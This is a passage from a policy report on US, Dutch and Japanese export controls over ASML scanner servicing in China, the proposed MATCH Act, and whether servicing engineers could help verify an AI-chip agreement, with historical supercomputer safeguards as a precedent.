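Beijing would probably also insist that the reporting duty apply everywhere. ASML's engineers would then have to file the same forms on TSMC's scanners in Taiwan, Samsung's in South Korea and Intel's in the United States. Those companies guard their production figures as closely as SMIC does, so governments that want reports from Chinese fabs would have to persuade their own chipmakers to accept the same reporting.

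## Rules on servicing scanners in China from 2022 to 2026

Engineers can report only on fabs they may still enter. Since 2022 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have made rules that affect who may service a scanner in China and what they may bring. None of the rules in force bans servicing outright. Most require a licence for a machine, its parts or its software, so they limit which repairs engineers can do more than which fabs they can visit.

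| In force from | Made by | Scanners | Customers in China | What needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | Any | Fabs that make advanced chips | American parts and software; any work by Americans |
| July 2023 | Japan | Immersion | All | Machines and related technology |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i and newer | All | Machines, special parts, software and technology |
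| November 2023 | US | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Fabs that make advanced chips | Machines and special parts |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Adds the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | All | As in September 2023 |
| December 2024 | US | Many kinds of equipment | All, with extra limits on named firms | Machines, except those from the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies |

### October 2022: Americans in advanced fabs

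The US Commerce Department released its first broad rules on Chinese chipmaking on 7 October 2022. They apply to fabs in China that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or memory chips above a certain density. Anyone who knowingly supplies such a fab with goods, software or technical information subject to US export controls needs a licence. A replacement laser part from Cymer's factory in California requires one even if a Dutch engineer brings it into the fab.

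The rules also restrict people. From 12 October, a "US person" needed a licence to service equipment in one of these fabs, even if the equipment contained nothing American. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. A Dutch engineer could therefore repair a scanner in SMIC's most advanced fab without this licence, but an American colleague could not. A Dutch specialist visiting Arizona would also have needed the licence to advise on the repair by telephone.

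The department applied a presumption of denial to applications for Chinese-owned fabs, meaning it would refuse them unless there was a special reason to grant them. It judged applications for foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, case by case.

These limits depend on what the fab makes, not on the scanner's model. ASML's American staff could service an NXT:1980i in a fab that made only 28 nm chips, but not in one that made 7 nm chips. To comply, a toolmaker has to know what its customer produces, which is the hardest thing for its engineers to confirm.

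### The Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023

On 23 July 2023, Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including immersion scanners such as Nikon's. The rule names no target country, but exporters have an easier procedure for 42 countries and territories, which do not include China.

The Dutch government announced its own plan in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, published the regulation in June and put it into force on 1 September. The regulation covers scanners that can print features of 45 nm or less and that have a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nm or less. That is the overlay error when the wafer sits on the same table for both exposures. ASML advertises 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i and 1.6 nm for the NXT:1980i, so only the newer model needed a Dutch licence. (Some accounts date the controls from 1 January 2024, because ASML could use licences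 it already had until the end of 2023.)

The Netherlands and Japan both control exports, including exports of technical knowledge. A toolmaker would need a licence before its engineer could bring a controlled part or teach a controlled technique. Neither country stops its engineers from entering an advanced Chinese fab, so neither had an equivalent to the October 2022 limits on Americans.

### The American rule of October 2023

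On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its scanner controls to machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm, effective a month later. The extension covered the NXT:1980i and the older NXT:1970i, but ASML needed an American licence only if the machine was going to a fab that made advanced chips.

The same rule also relaxed the limits on individual Americans. It exempted those working for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, as long as owners in China do not hold a majority stake. An American on ASML's payroll could therefore service Dutch equipment in an advanced Chinese fab again. The exemption did not cover American companies themselves or American parts, so Cymer still needed a licence to supply such a fab.

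Around the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's licence to ship two newer models, the NXT:2050i and the NXT:2100i, and ASML announced this on 1 January 2024. The regulation itself did not change. ASML then told investors it did not expect licences to ship the NXT:2000i or anything newer to China in 2024. By the CTS count, few of China's immersion scanners are known to be models this new.

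### What the Netherlands changed in September 2024

The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i came under Dutch export control on 7 September 2024. ASML then had to seek licences from the Dutch government instead of the US government, because the American rule of October 2023 exempted these models if the exporting country put them on its own control list.

The American licence applied only to advanced fabs, while the Dutch one applies to every Chinese customer. The Dutch licence also covers specially designed spare parts and software, so replacing a failed part or installing an update can require a licence even if the scanner has been in the fab for years. A toolmaker can apply for one licence that covers many such deliveries, so the expiry date of a parts licence can matter as much as the rule itself.

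The Dutch government evidently grants many of these licences, since the NXT:1980i machines that CTS counts for 2025 all arrived under Dutch control.

A week before the change, Bloomberg had reported a much tougher plan, under which the government would let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of 2024. Two members of the Dutch parliament asked about it, and the trade minister, Reinette Klever, answered on 4 October (Tweede Kamer, 2024). She denied that the government wanted to restrict ASML's exports and said the measure only controlled them. Asked how many licences for parts for Chinese machines were about to expire, she declined to discuss individual licences. The public therefore knows that the Netherlands took over licensing of two models, but not whether it let any parts licences lapse.

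The US had been asking for more than this since at least April 2024, when Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, said it was discussing with its allies which equipment their companies should stop servicing. In February 2025, according to Bloomberg, Trump administration officials talked to the Dutch and Japanese governments about stopping ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers from maintaining machines in China. Neither government is known to have agreed. The Netherlands did extend its controls in April 2025, but to certain measuring and inspection machines.

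### How American law reaches a Dutch scanner

ASML assembles its scanners in Veldhoven, and Washington has four ways of claiming authority over them:

- **American parts.** A part made in the United States stays under American export rules after it leaves the country, including when it arrives as a spare.
- **The American share of the machine.** A foreign machine comes under the rules if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. For exports to China this is normally 25 percent, but Washington can lower it to zero for particular goods, as it did for the NXT:1980i in 2023.
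- **American technology.** Under the "foreign direct product rule", a machine with no American parts can still come under US control if its maker used certain American technology, software or factory equipment to produce it.
- **American people.** The 2022 limits on US persons follow the engineer's nationality, residence or location.

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department greatly expanded the third of these. It now applied to many kinds of chipmaking equipment if the machine contained a chip made with American technology, which nearly every chip is. The department also added 140 entities to its trade blacklist and set stricter rules for some of them.

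But the rule exempted equipment from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. ASML's scanners from Veldhoven therefore stayed under Dutch control, although the US government had now set out a legal theory that could cover all of them. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt, so equipment sent from ASML's sites there could still need an American licence.

If ASML kept servicing machines in breach of these rules, the US could cut off its access to American technology, fine it and even seize assets, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. That technology includes Cymer's lasers, without which ASML could hardly build scanners.

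Chiu argues that existing rules let the US government act against servicing by companies from allied countries. He thinks this servicing speeds up China's work on its own immersion scanners. If he is right about the law, the Commerce Department could restrict ASML's engineers without waiting for Congress, but it has so far chosen to exempt the Netherlands.

### The MATCH Act as introduced

In April 2026, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills in both chambers. The aim, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026), was to put companies like ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same curbs as their American competitors. Representative Baumgartner introduced the House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April. Senators Ricketts, Kim, Risch and Schumer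 introduced the Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April.

Both texts restrict servicing in two overlapping ways. The first, "countrywide controls", would require a licence to export or *service* listed equipment anywhere in China, with a policy of denying it. The list includes every immersion scanner, in the House version "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". ASML's immersion exports were only partly restricted at that time (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*).

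The second depends on who the customer is. The same policy of denial would apply to servicing nearly any equipment in a "covered facility", including ASML's older dry scanners. Covered facilities include Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips and every plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, even if it makes only older chips. For those five companies, nobody would have to establish what a fab produces, which makes the rule much easier to enforce than the October 2022 rule. The House text also covers any plant that one of them has ever owned, so selling a fab would not exempt it.

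Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls. The exemption mentions "exports" to these fabs but not servicing. The drafters presumably meant to exempt both, since a fab gains little from buying a scanner it cannot have repaired.

Servicing itself has a very wide definition in both bills. It applies "whether in-person or remote" and covers:

- installation, calibration and repair
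- testing and diagnosis
- software updates
- training and advice on maintenance

An ASML specialist in South Korea who read a fault code from a scanner in Hefei would be servicing it. ASML's continuous monitoring over its network might also count as servicing. Neither text exempts a visit that only confirms a machine's location, and neither requires a toolmaker to report what it knows before leaving.

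### The 150 days

The bills would give American officials a timetable that starts on the day the law takes effect:

1. By day 60, they list the equipment and fabs that the law covers.
2. By day 90, they brief Congress on their talks with allied governments.
3. By day 150, they certify whether the allies have adopted matching controls. If an ally has not, the US applies its own controls to that ally's equipment.
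4. A single waiver can postpone the third step by up to 90 days, if the ally is already taking concrete steps.

If the act became law on 20 December 2026, for example, the Netherlands would have until 19 May 2027, or until 17 August 2027 with the waiver.

The sponsors make this requirement sound looser than it is in the bills. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* and the Office of Representative Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* both say that American controls would follow if allies "cannot demonstrate progress" in 150 days. Under the bills, progress earns an ally only the waiver, and to avoid American controls it must have put its own controls into force.

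The two versions differ in substance on servicing. ChinaTalk considers the overall difference mainly one of tone, and the Senate text does put more weight on diplomacy and positive incentives. The Senate version would treat each ally separately, extending American servicing controls only to equipment from those that had not complied. Under the House version, one ally's failure to comply would trigger an American licence requirement for all servicing in covered facilities, whoever made the machine. ASML's engineers could then come under US licensing because South Korea had not matched American controls, even if the Netherlands had matched them all. Officials could later lift the requirement for a country that had complied. The House version would also expire after five years, while the Senate version has no end date.

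Both bills reach foreign equipment by extending the legal theory behind the December 2024 rules. They cover any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, however little, or chips presumably designed or made with American technology. That likely includes every ASML and Nikon scanner.

### From a policy of denial to a licence

The House bill began to change within two weeks. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) reported on 17 April, citing Reuters, that lawmakers were scaling it back but keeping the nationwide restriction on immersion scanners. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* adds that toolmakers would still need a licence to service equipment in covered facilities, but that applications would no longer face a policy of denial. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by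 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, starting from Baumgartner's substitute text (committee record, 2026).

By July the MATCH Act had a route to becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so lawmakers like to attach other measures to it. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks' office, reported on 15 July that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. Semafor reported in late August that the White House opposed all three, while three conservative groups wrote to House leaders demanding that they keep the measures in.

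On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, which Politico called a significant endorsement (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed, and cited a Bloomberg report that they might release the defence package within days. It also reported that the negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

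That description fits the change the House made in April. It also overstates how much the original differed, because the first texts already relied on licences, which officials would have had to refuse. The reported compromise keeps the licences but lets officials grant them. The number of engineers who could still go to China would then depend on how the Commerce Department used that discretion, and a later administration could use it differently.

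As of 4 December the negotiators had apparently not published the final text, so it remains unclear whether the licence would apply to every immersion scanner in China or only to those in covered facilities. Congress still had to pass the package, and President Trump still had to sign it.

Unlike a ban, licences could help a monitor, because the Commerce Department often attaches conditions to them and could require ASML to confirm each scanner's serial number and location at every visit. None of the reports on the compromise mentions such a condition, and Beijing would surely object to one.

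### What the Dutch government objects to

The Netherlands says it shares the general worry about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but it opposes an American law that decides what a Dutch company may do. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, set this out on 12 May in answers published by Tweede Kamer (2026). He wrote that Dutch policy is "surgical" (in translation), meaning that the government singles out no country, judges each application on its merits, and does not treat a control as a ban. Refusing every application for China would conflict with all three principles, even if the Netherlands chose to do so itself.

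He also told parliament that, under the servicing clause, companies might no longer be able to maintain machines at certain customers without a licence, even machines they had already delivered. The real effect, he said, would depend on later regulations and exceptions. His reading is narrower than the introduced bills, whose countrywide controls would cover servicing at nearly every Chinese-owned fab.

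Hoogeveen, the member who had asked the questions, also wanted to know whether a servicing ban would amount to forced breach of contract. Sjoerdsma did not address that, and he left it open again when the subject came up in the answers of 15 June, also published by Tweede Kamer (2026). He wrote that European law offers ways to soften the effect of foreign laws, but he would not speculate about using any of them against the MATCH Act. The strongest is probably the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws it lists. If the EU listed the MATCH Act, ASML would have to break either European or American law.

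The Dutch government's tone hardened in November, when a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) described the Dutch position as a formal rejection of the MATCH Act, though the Netherlands has no vote on the bill.

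A week later Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed anyway, he said, he would formally ask Washington not to enforce it. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). Jetten argued that ASML's loss of market share would also hurt the United States.

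A request not to enforce the act might have some chance of succeeding if the compromise gives the Commerce Department discretion over licences. The request would have had much less chance under the April texts, which required the department to deny licences.

### China's decree against foreign laws

Beijing has prepared penalties for companies that obey foreign laws it objects to. By June 2026 it had issued a decree on what it calls unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. According to Sjoerdsma's answers, published by Tweede Kamer, the decree allows countermeasures, which can apply outside China, against foreign laws that in Beijing's view violate international law and harm Chinese interests. Beijing also announced a "Malicious Entity List" of foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out such laws. When a member of parliament asked what the list would mean for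 Dutch companies, Sjoerdsma declined to speculate.

The decree adds to the risk of a lawsuit under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If ASML cancelled a service contract with SMIC because of the MATCH Act, SMIC could sue ASML, and the government could put ASML on the list. In July, as the three American bills moved towards inclusion in the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to IO+, the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* had reported by October that ASML risked coming under pressure from both sides.

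ASML's legal position in China would be somewhat better if the Dutch government issued the order to stop. The decree would apply less clearly, because ASML would be following its own country's law rather than an extraterritorial one. Beijing could still argue that the Dutch had acted under American pressure, and it has other ways to punish a foreign supplier. The Dutch government would also have to answer for a policy it has opposed for most of 2026.

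## How the servicing rules changed engineers' access to Chinese fabs

American toolmakers began pulling staff out of Chinese fabs within days of the US rules of 7 October 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported on 12 October that KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting machines already installed at YMTC, the Chinese memory maker, and were withdrawing their employees stationed there. KLA's machines inspect wafers for defects and Lam's etch them, while ASML makes scanners, but engineers from all three companies had worked in the same cleanrooms and would have noticed many of the same things.

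ASML told its American employees that week to stop serving any customer in China, directly or indirectly, while it worked out what the rules required. The order went further than the law, which covered only fabs that make advanced chips. A week later ASML told investors it expected little direct effect, since it could keep shipping scanners from the Netherlands.

Some of the first withdrawals didn't last. KLA had also planned to stop serving the Chinese plant of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, but the US government gave SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC one-year authorisations for their fabs in China. Suppliers could also return to Chinese-owned fabs that made only older chips, because the rules had never covered those fabs.

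It is harder to tell who returned to the advanced Chinese fabs. Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that Lam could not ship a certain etching chamber to China from its American factories, but could legally sell the same chamber from its Malaysian factory to an advanced Chinese fab. The sale was legal even if the fab was on the US trade blacklist, as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing the chamber. The December 2024 rules do not exempt Malaysia, so they presumably closed much of this route. ASML's American staff have been allowed to service Dutch equipment in advanced fabs again since late 2023, but there seems to be no public record of how many do.

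These rules changed who does the servicing as well as how much of it gets done. American engineers, who could most easily have talked to American officials, left first. Their most likely replacements were local staff, who would face the greatest legal danger if they reported anything.

### What the scanner makers may still service

ASML has said that it can service some restricted machines as long as it uses no American content, and that the limits affect few fabs. In October 2023, Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said that the new American rule would affect sales to only six Chinese factories, according to *Dutch MPs criticise new US export ban on ASML chip machine*. Six is a small share of China's fabs, but the rule covered only advanced fabs, so these are the ones a monitor of AI chips would most want to see. Her figure covers sales, so it does not show how many fabs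 lost service.

Engineers can only partly service a scanner without using American content, because replacement parts for the Cymer laser need an American licence. An advanced fab has to find these parts elsewhere, perhaps in its own stockpile or from a dealer. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, also makes lasers that fit ASML's scanners.

Dutch policy evidently left ASML with access to Chinese fabs that its American peers had lost. In 2024, Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* reported that earlier Dutch departures from American policy had affected only ASML's freedom to maintain and repair machines in China. A Bloomberg report that August, reposted on SemiWiki, said a servicing ban would put ASML under the same constraints as American companies such as Applied Materials.

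ASML's engineers still had access to Chinese fabs in 2026. Van Gerven wrote that the Dutch government, unlike Washington, continued to allow servicing and repair in China. In August, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cited a Dutch report that Washington was preparing to press for an end to nearly all such sales and servicing.

Nikon and Canon do not appear to have published anything as specific. Japan's rules do not keep Nikon's engineers out of Chinese fabs, and most of Canon's service work there probably continues as normal, except where its engineers would need American parts in an advanced fab.

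### Which fabs engineers can still enter

Nobody publishes a list of the Chinese fabs that toolmakers' engineers visit. The rules and the scattered evidence suggest roughly this division:

| Fabs in China | Remaining access for scanner engineers | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned, older chips only | Close to normal, but special parts need licences and upgrades face limits | Good on the rules, thin on actual visits |
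| Foreign-owned (Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC) | Close to normal, with American approval | Good, because the approvals are public |
| Chinese-owned, advanced chips | Partial: non-American staff and parts | Indirect |
| Secret plants and laboratories | None known | Very poor |

The best evidence on engineers' access to advanced Chinese fabs is sales data. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that non-American toolmakers sold only slightly less to restricted Chinese companies in early 2025 than in 2024. New machines need installing, so these toolmakers' engineers very probably still work in some of the companies' plants. But the committee's figures are broken down by company rather than by fab. SMIC, for example, runs both advanced and older fabs, so the sales could have gone mainly to older ones.

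A fab can also lose access to American engineers after its machines arrive. The committee describes "substitute entities" that could buy American equipment when restricted companies could not, until the US government restricted them too, possibly as late as December 2024. American engineers could have installed a machine at one of these entities one year and been barred from servicing it the next. The toolmaker would then know where the machine had been, but would have no later visit to confirm that it was still there.

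Engineers' access has therefore shrunk most at the advanced fabs, as intended. The change was drastic for American toolmakers and apparently much smaller for ASML, which lost American parts, some American staff for about a year, and most chances to upgrade machines. A monitor interested mainly in scanners has lost less than one would have expected from the news in October 2022. The size of the difference is unknown because no toolmaker has published records of its visits to these fabs before and after the rules.

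### What replaced the toolmakers

Chinese fabs have filled the gaps with their own technicians, local contractors and second-hand parts. Some would have done so anyway to save money, but the restrictions gave them another reason, because they could lose their suppliers the next time the rules change.

Fabs may also worry that ASML could stop their machines remotely. Baazil and Koc reported that ASML employees had told Dutch officials the company could do this to its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML has not said that it could do the same to an immersion scanner in Shanghai, but a cautious fab manager there might still disconnect the scanner from the network. ASML would then be unable to monitor it between visits.

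There is some evidence that Chinese engineers are taking machines apart, most of it from the EUV project in Shenzhen. Reuters reported in December 2025 that about 100 recent graduates there were dismantling and reassembling components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera filmed each desk. According to The Economist, the government aims for the project's prototype to make working chips by 2028. These reports do not show that the components came from a scanner that ASML was still servicing.

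In October 2025 The National Interest, an American magazine, published an unsourced story about Chinese technicians who took apart a DUV scanner, could not get it working again and called ASML for help. Nobody seems to have confirmed the story, so it deserves little weight. Even so, an engineer who came to repair a scanner would quickly see that someone had dismantled it, so a fab that still wants ASML's help has a reason not to take one apart.

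The better-documented cases of copying involve former employees and confidential information. In 2018 an American court ruled that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Baazil and Koc describe an employee who took confidential data from ASML's headquarters and then went to work for Huawei. Ending service in China would not have prevented either case.

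### Would ending service stop advanced production?

The American Enterprise Institute argues that China's immersion scanners could keep running indefinitely if ASML continues to maintain them, which would undermine every other export limit. It wants the US to work with the Dutch government to end this maintenance. If that fails, the US could restrict the American parts and software that ASML uses to service the scanners. The institute acknowledges that this would cost ASML revenue, cause friction with the Netherlands and probably lead China to retaliate.

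CNAS (2025) expects that the immersion fleet would degrade significantly within a year without regular maintenance. Both estimates depend on the six-month service interval, which comes from one unnamed expert.

Even a large decline might not end advanced production. By the earlier estimate, about 20 scanners could handle China's current output of advanced wafers, and nearly 100 could handle its reported target. If two-thirds of the 343 delivered scanners stopped working after a cut-off, the remaining 114 would still be enough for the target, provided the fabs used all of them for advanced wafers and stripped the others for parts.

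They would have to cooperate to do this, which competing companies normally wouldn't, but the state owns many of them. In 2024, state-owned companies provided most of the Chinese revenue of the toolmakers that the House committee examined, so Beijing could probably order a good deal of sharing.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that all working scanners are equal. A poorly calibrated scanner may lose the accurate overlay that multi-patterning needs long before it stops printing ordinary chips. Advanced production would then suffer first, as the American Enterprise Institute hopes. The outcome depends on how well Chinese technicians can maintain overlay without ASML, and there is little public evidence on that.

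CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt end to servicing would reduce output at the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Memory is already scarce, and analysts widely expect the shortage to last well into the 2030s, so lower output could raise prices for cloud companies and consumer electronics makers outside China too.

### Would it help China build its own scanners?

Chiu argues that servicing by American and allied companies speeds up China's work on its own immersion scanners, which are not yet ready for production. A likely reason is that Chinese fabs test domestic machines beside foreign ones, and a well-maintained ASML scanner is a better benchmark than a failing one.

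ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, predicted the opposite in October 2026, telling reporters that the MATCH Act would accelerate China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Reuters had similarly predicted two years earlier, in an explainer carried by BusinessLive (2024), that Chinese chipmakers would be highly motivated to find alternatives to ASML's equipment.

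ASML has an obvious interest in this argument. According to Euronext, its shares fell about 10 percent in two days when Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna was starting to make immersion scanners. The argument may still be right, but ASML's managers would have reason to make it whether or not it was true.

CNAS answers that China has been trying to replace foreign chip technology for over a decade and that new restrictions will not change its aim. China's earlier plans support this. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, a government industrial plan, already called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Although China was already motivated, it missed the target for immersion scanners.

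Whatever the government's aim, a new toolmaker needs fabs that will tolerate its unreliable early machines and help improve them. An SMIC manager who can keep an NXT:1980i running has little reason to spend months on a domestic machine that prints worse. If ASML left, the manager might have to. ASML's prediction is therefore more plausible as a claim about Chinese fabs than about the government.

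Any effect would still take time to appear in production figures, because Aishengna plans so few machines for 2026 and 2027 that its output is likely to be limited more by what it can build than by what fabs will buy.

The pseudonymous engineer @lithos_graphein argues more specifically against a cut-off, saying it would hand Aishengna some 350 ASML scanners, worth over $25 billion, to service and take apart. He considers the data they generate even more valuable than the hardware. ASML uses these data to improve its machines, and even the fabs that run the scanners cannot see them. He thinks a Chinese toolmaker could learn from the data how to develop a competing machine. He would rather let China keep buying some immersion scanners, because their presence keeps any rival out of the market.

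Part of this is convincing. A Chinese fab could already let Aishengna's engineers study its scanners, but it would risk losing ASML's help if ASML found out. A cut-off would remove that risk. The claim about data is harder to assess. If the fabs cannot read the data today, Aishengna would first have to get past ASML's software, and even then the data might be of limited use to someone who did not design the machine.

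Gilli and colleagues' doubts about reverse engineering suggest that Aishengna would also make only modest gains from the hardware, since taking a machine apart would not give it ASML's experience or supplier relationships. Their doubts concern EUV, though, and immersion scanners are older and simpler, so they should be easier to copy. @lithos_graphein's prediction that China would soon escape export controls altogether seems too strong, but Aishengna would surely learn something from servicing hundreds of ASML scanners.

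### Losing sight of the machines

Hardly anyone in this dispute discusses what outsiders would no longer know about Chinese fabs if servicing were cut off. The MATCH Act's supporters write about production, and its critics write mostly about competition. The Chinese report on the November 2026 speech by ASML's chief executive mentioned the lost knowledge of the machines, but treated it as a loss to ASML. Nobody seems to have argued publicly that a cut-off would make an agreement on AI chips harder to verify.

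The closest precedent is an offer that ASML denies making. According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, Baazil and Koc's book says that Washington wanted ASML to stop servicing machines already in China. In the book's account, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, offered to have the company's engineers report on developments inside the fabs if it could keep its service business there. A senior American official quoted in the book described this role as being Washington's "eyes and ears". If the book is right, at least two people in 2023 understood that ending service would also end a source of information.

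A monitor would probably not lose very much at present if engineers could no longer enter Chinese fabs, because no verifying body receives their observations and governments see only what they learn through licensing and occasional questions. Outsiders have also discovered important things without the engineers, including SMIC's 7 nm chips. A fab that wanted to hide a scanner would already be maintaining it without ASML.

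The larger loss would come later, if states reached an agreement. They would need to know where several hundred scanners were, and ASML's last evidence might be years old. By then, fabs could have moved some scanners, stripped others, and swapped lenses and stages among the rest, leaving even the machines' identities in doubt. A servicing cut-off would give fabs good reasons to do all of this. Inspectors could still count the scanners they found, but it would be much harder to tell whether any were missing.

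A servicing ban based on the customer, like the American rule of October 2022, removes engineers from advanced fabs and leaves them in the others. The American Enterprise Institute wants a rule based on what the machine can do, so that a fab Washington has not listed cannot keep capable scanners running. This is a sensible way to close a gap in export controls, but because nearly every immersion scanner in China can be used for multi-patterning, it could end ASML's visits to almost all of them, including those in fabs that have done nothing wrong.

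Governments could reduce the loss by asking for a final count before service ended. Ten engineers each checking one scanner a day could visit all 343 in about 35 working days, plus travel. They would record each machine's serial number, location, wafer count and lens values. The MATCH Act's 150-day timetable leaves enough time for this, though the bills contain no provision for it. Some fabs would refuse, particularly those that already do their own maintenance. Others might agree in exchange for a last service and a supply of parts.

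### Reporting as a condition of a licence

A government could keep getting information about the fabs if it licensed servicing instead of banning it, and allowed each repair only if the engineer reported the scanner's serial number, location and wafer count. If the fab refused to allow the report, ASML could not do the repair. The licences in the reported compromise on the MATCH Act could include this condition.

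Dutch licences could also carry a reporting condition, but it would cover fewer visits because not every job needs a licence. In the earlier example, a scanner in China that received no upgrade had 15 visits in a year: ten monthly checks, two major services and three repairs. If the checks required no controlled parts, technology or software, the licence would require at most five reports a year. Those reports could still show every few months that the scanner had not moved.

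The fab would have to accept the licence's reporting condition, and whether it did would depend on what it had to hide and how much it needed ASML. A fab that makes chips for home appliances might be willing to report its wafer counts to keep its scanners running. SMIC would object strongly, especially if the reports went to the US government. Beijing could also forbid all Chinese fabs to accept the condition, which would turn the licence into a ban. Acceptance would be more likely if the reports went to an international body, with a copy for the Chinese government.

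A refusal would be informative but would not prove cheating. A fab might refuse because it makes undeclared AI chips, wants to protect an ordinary customer's secrets, or has managers who resent American conditions. A monitor could use refusals to decide which fabs to ask about first.

Such a condition also weakens as Chinese fabs learn to manage without ASML. In 2026 many of them still depend on its engineers for difficult repairs and on its software for accurate printing. If Aishengna or a local contractor can do the same work in 2030, a fab will be able to refuse the reporting condition and keep its scanners running.

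## Earlier cases of suppliers watching over exported machines

Starting in the 1980s, the US government let American companies sell supercomputers to countries it did not fully trust, on condition that someone, often an employee of the supplier, watched what the customer ran on them. Some makers of machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, later added a lock that stops a machine if its owner moves it.

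### The supercomputer safeguard plans

Supercomputers in the 1980s posed much the same problem as immersion scanners do now, because the same machine could forecast the monsoon or simulate the shock wave that sets off a nuclear warhead. In 1984 the US and Japan, then the only suppliers, negotiated a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" to control exports. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the system worked until the mid- to late 1980s. The early machines were hard to acquire or use in secret because they were large, few in number and needed long-term vendor support.

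Goodman, Levin and colleagues, in *High-Performance Computing*, give similar reasons why it was relatively easy to know where every machine was in the early 1990s. Cray Research, the best-known American maker, had just over 300 of its main machines and nearly 100 of a smaller model in use worldwide. China has about as many immersion scanners. Each type of computer came from a single company and took considerable effort to install. Goodman and colleagues were less confident about monitoring how the computers were used, because monitors had trouble telling applications apart while they ran.

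The fullest public list of what a supplier might have to do is in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The bureau, which later became BIS, set out 36 possible conditions and chose among them for each licence. Several gave work to the supplier's staff:

- They stayed at the site for a set period, or were readily available, and guided the customer's security personnel.
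- They were present when the customer opened accounts, assigned passwords or took random samples of data.
- They did all the maintenance and kept the few spare parts where only they could reach them.
- Together with the security personnel, they wrote a monthly report on how the customer used the machine.

The supplier also had to tell the bureau immediately about any possible violation. The bureau could then suspend the licence or hold back spare parts. American rules put no general duty of this kind on scanner makers today.

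The 1996 list also included a way of checking what the machine was used for. The customer's scientists could write and test programs fairly freely, but the security personnel and the supplier's staff had to certify a program before it could run with the machine's full resources. The operating system then recorded how each job ran, so the monitors could build a statistical profile of the program. A weapons simulation labeled as a weather model would probably have had a different profile from a real weather model.

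The equivalent for a scanner would be for ASML to approve each mask before the fab used it in volume, and then count the exposures made with it. Chipmakers would be very unlikely to let ASML approve their masks, but they might accept the count.

### India's two Crays

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. By December 1986 it had been deadlocked with the United States for a year over safeguards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India objected that American operators and surprise inspections would infringe its sovereignty, and Washington had reportedly dropped both demands. The two governments signed in October 1987, after India settled for a one-processor Cray instead of the two-processor model it had requested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.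 India's weather forecasting centre, NCMRWF, says the machine was dedicated on 25 March 1989.

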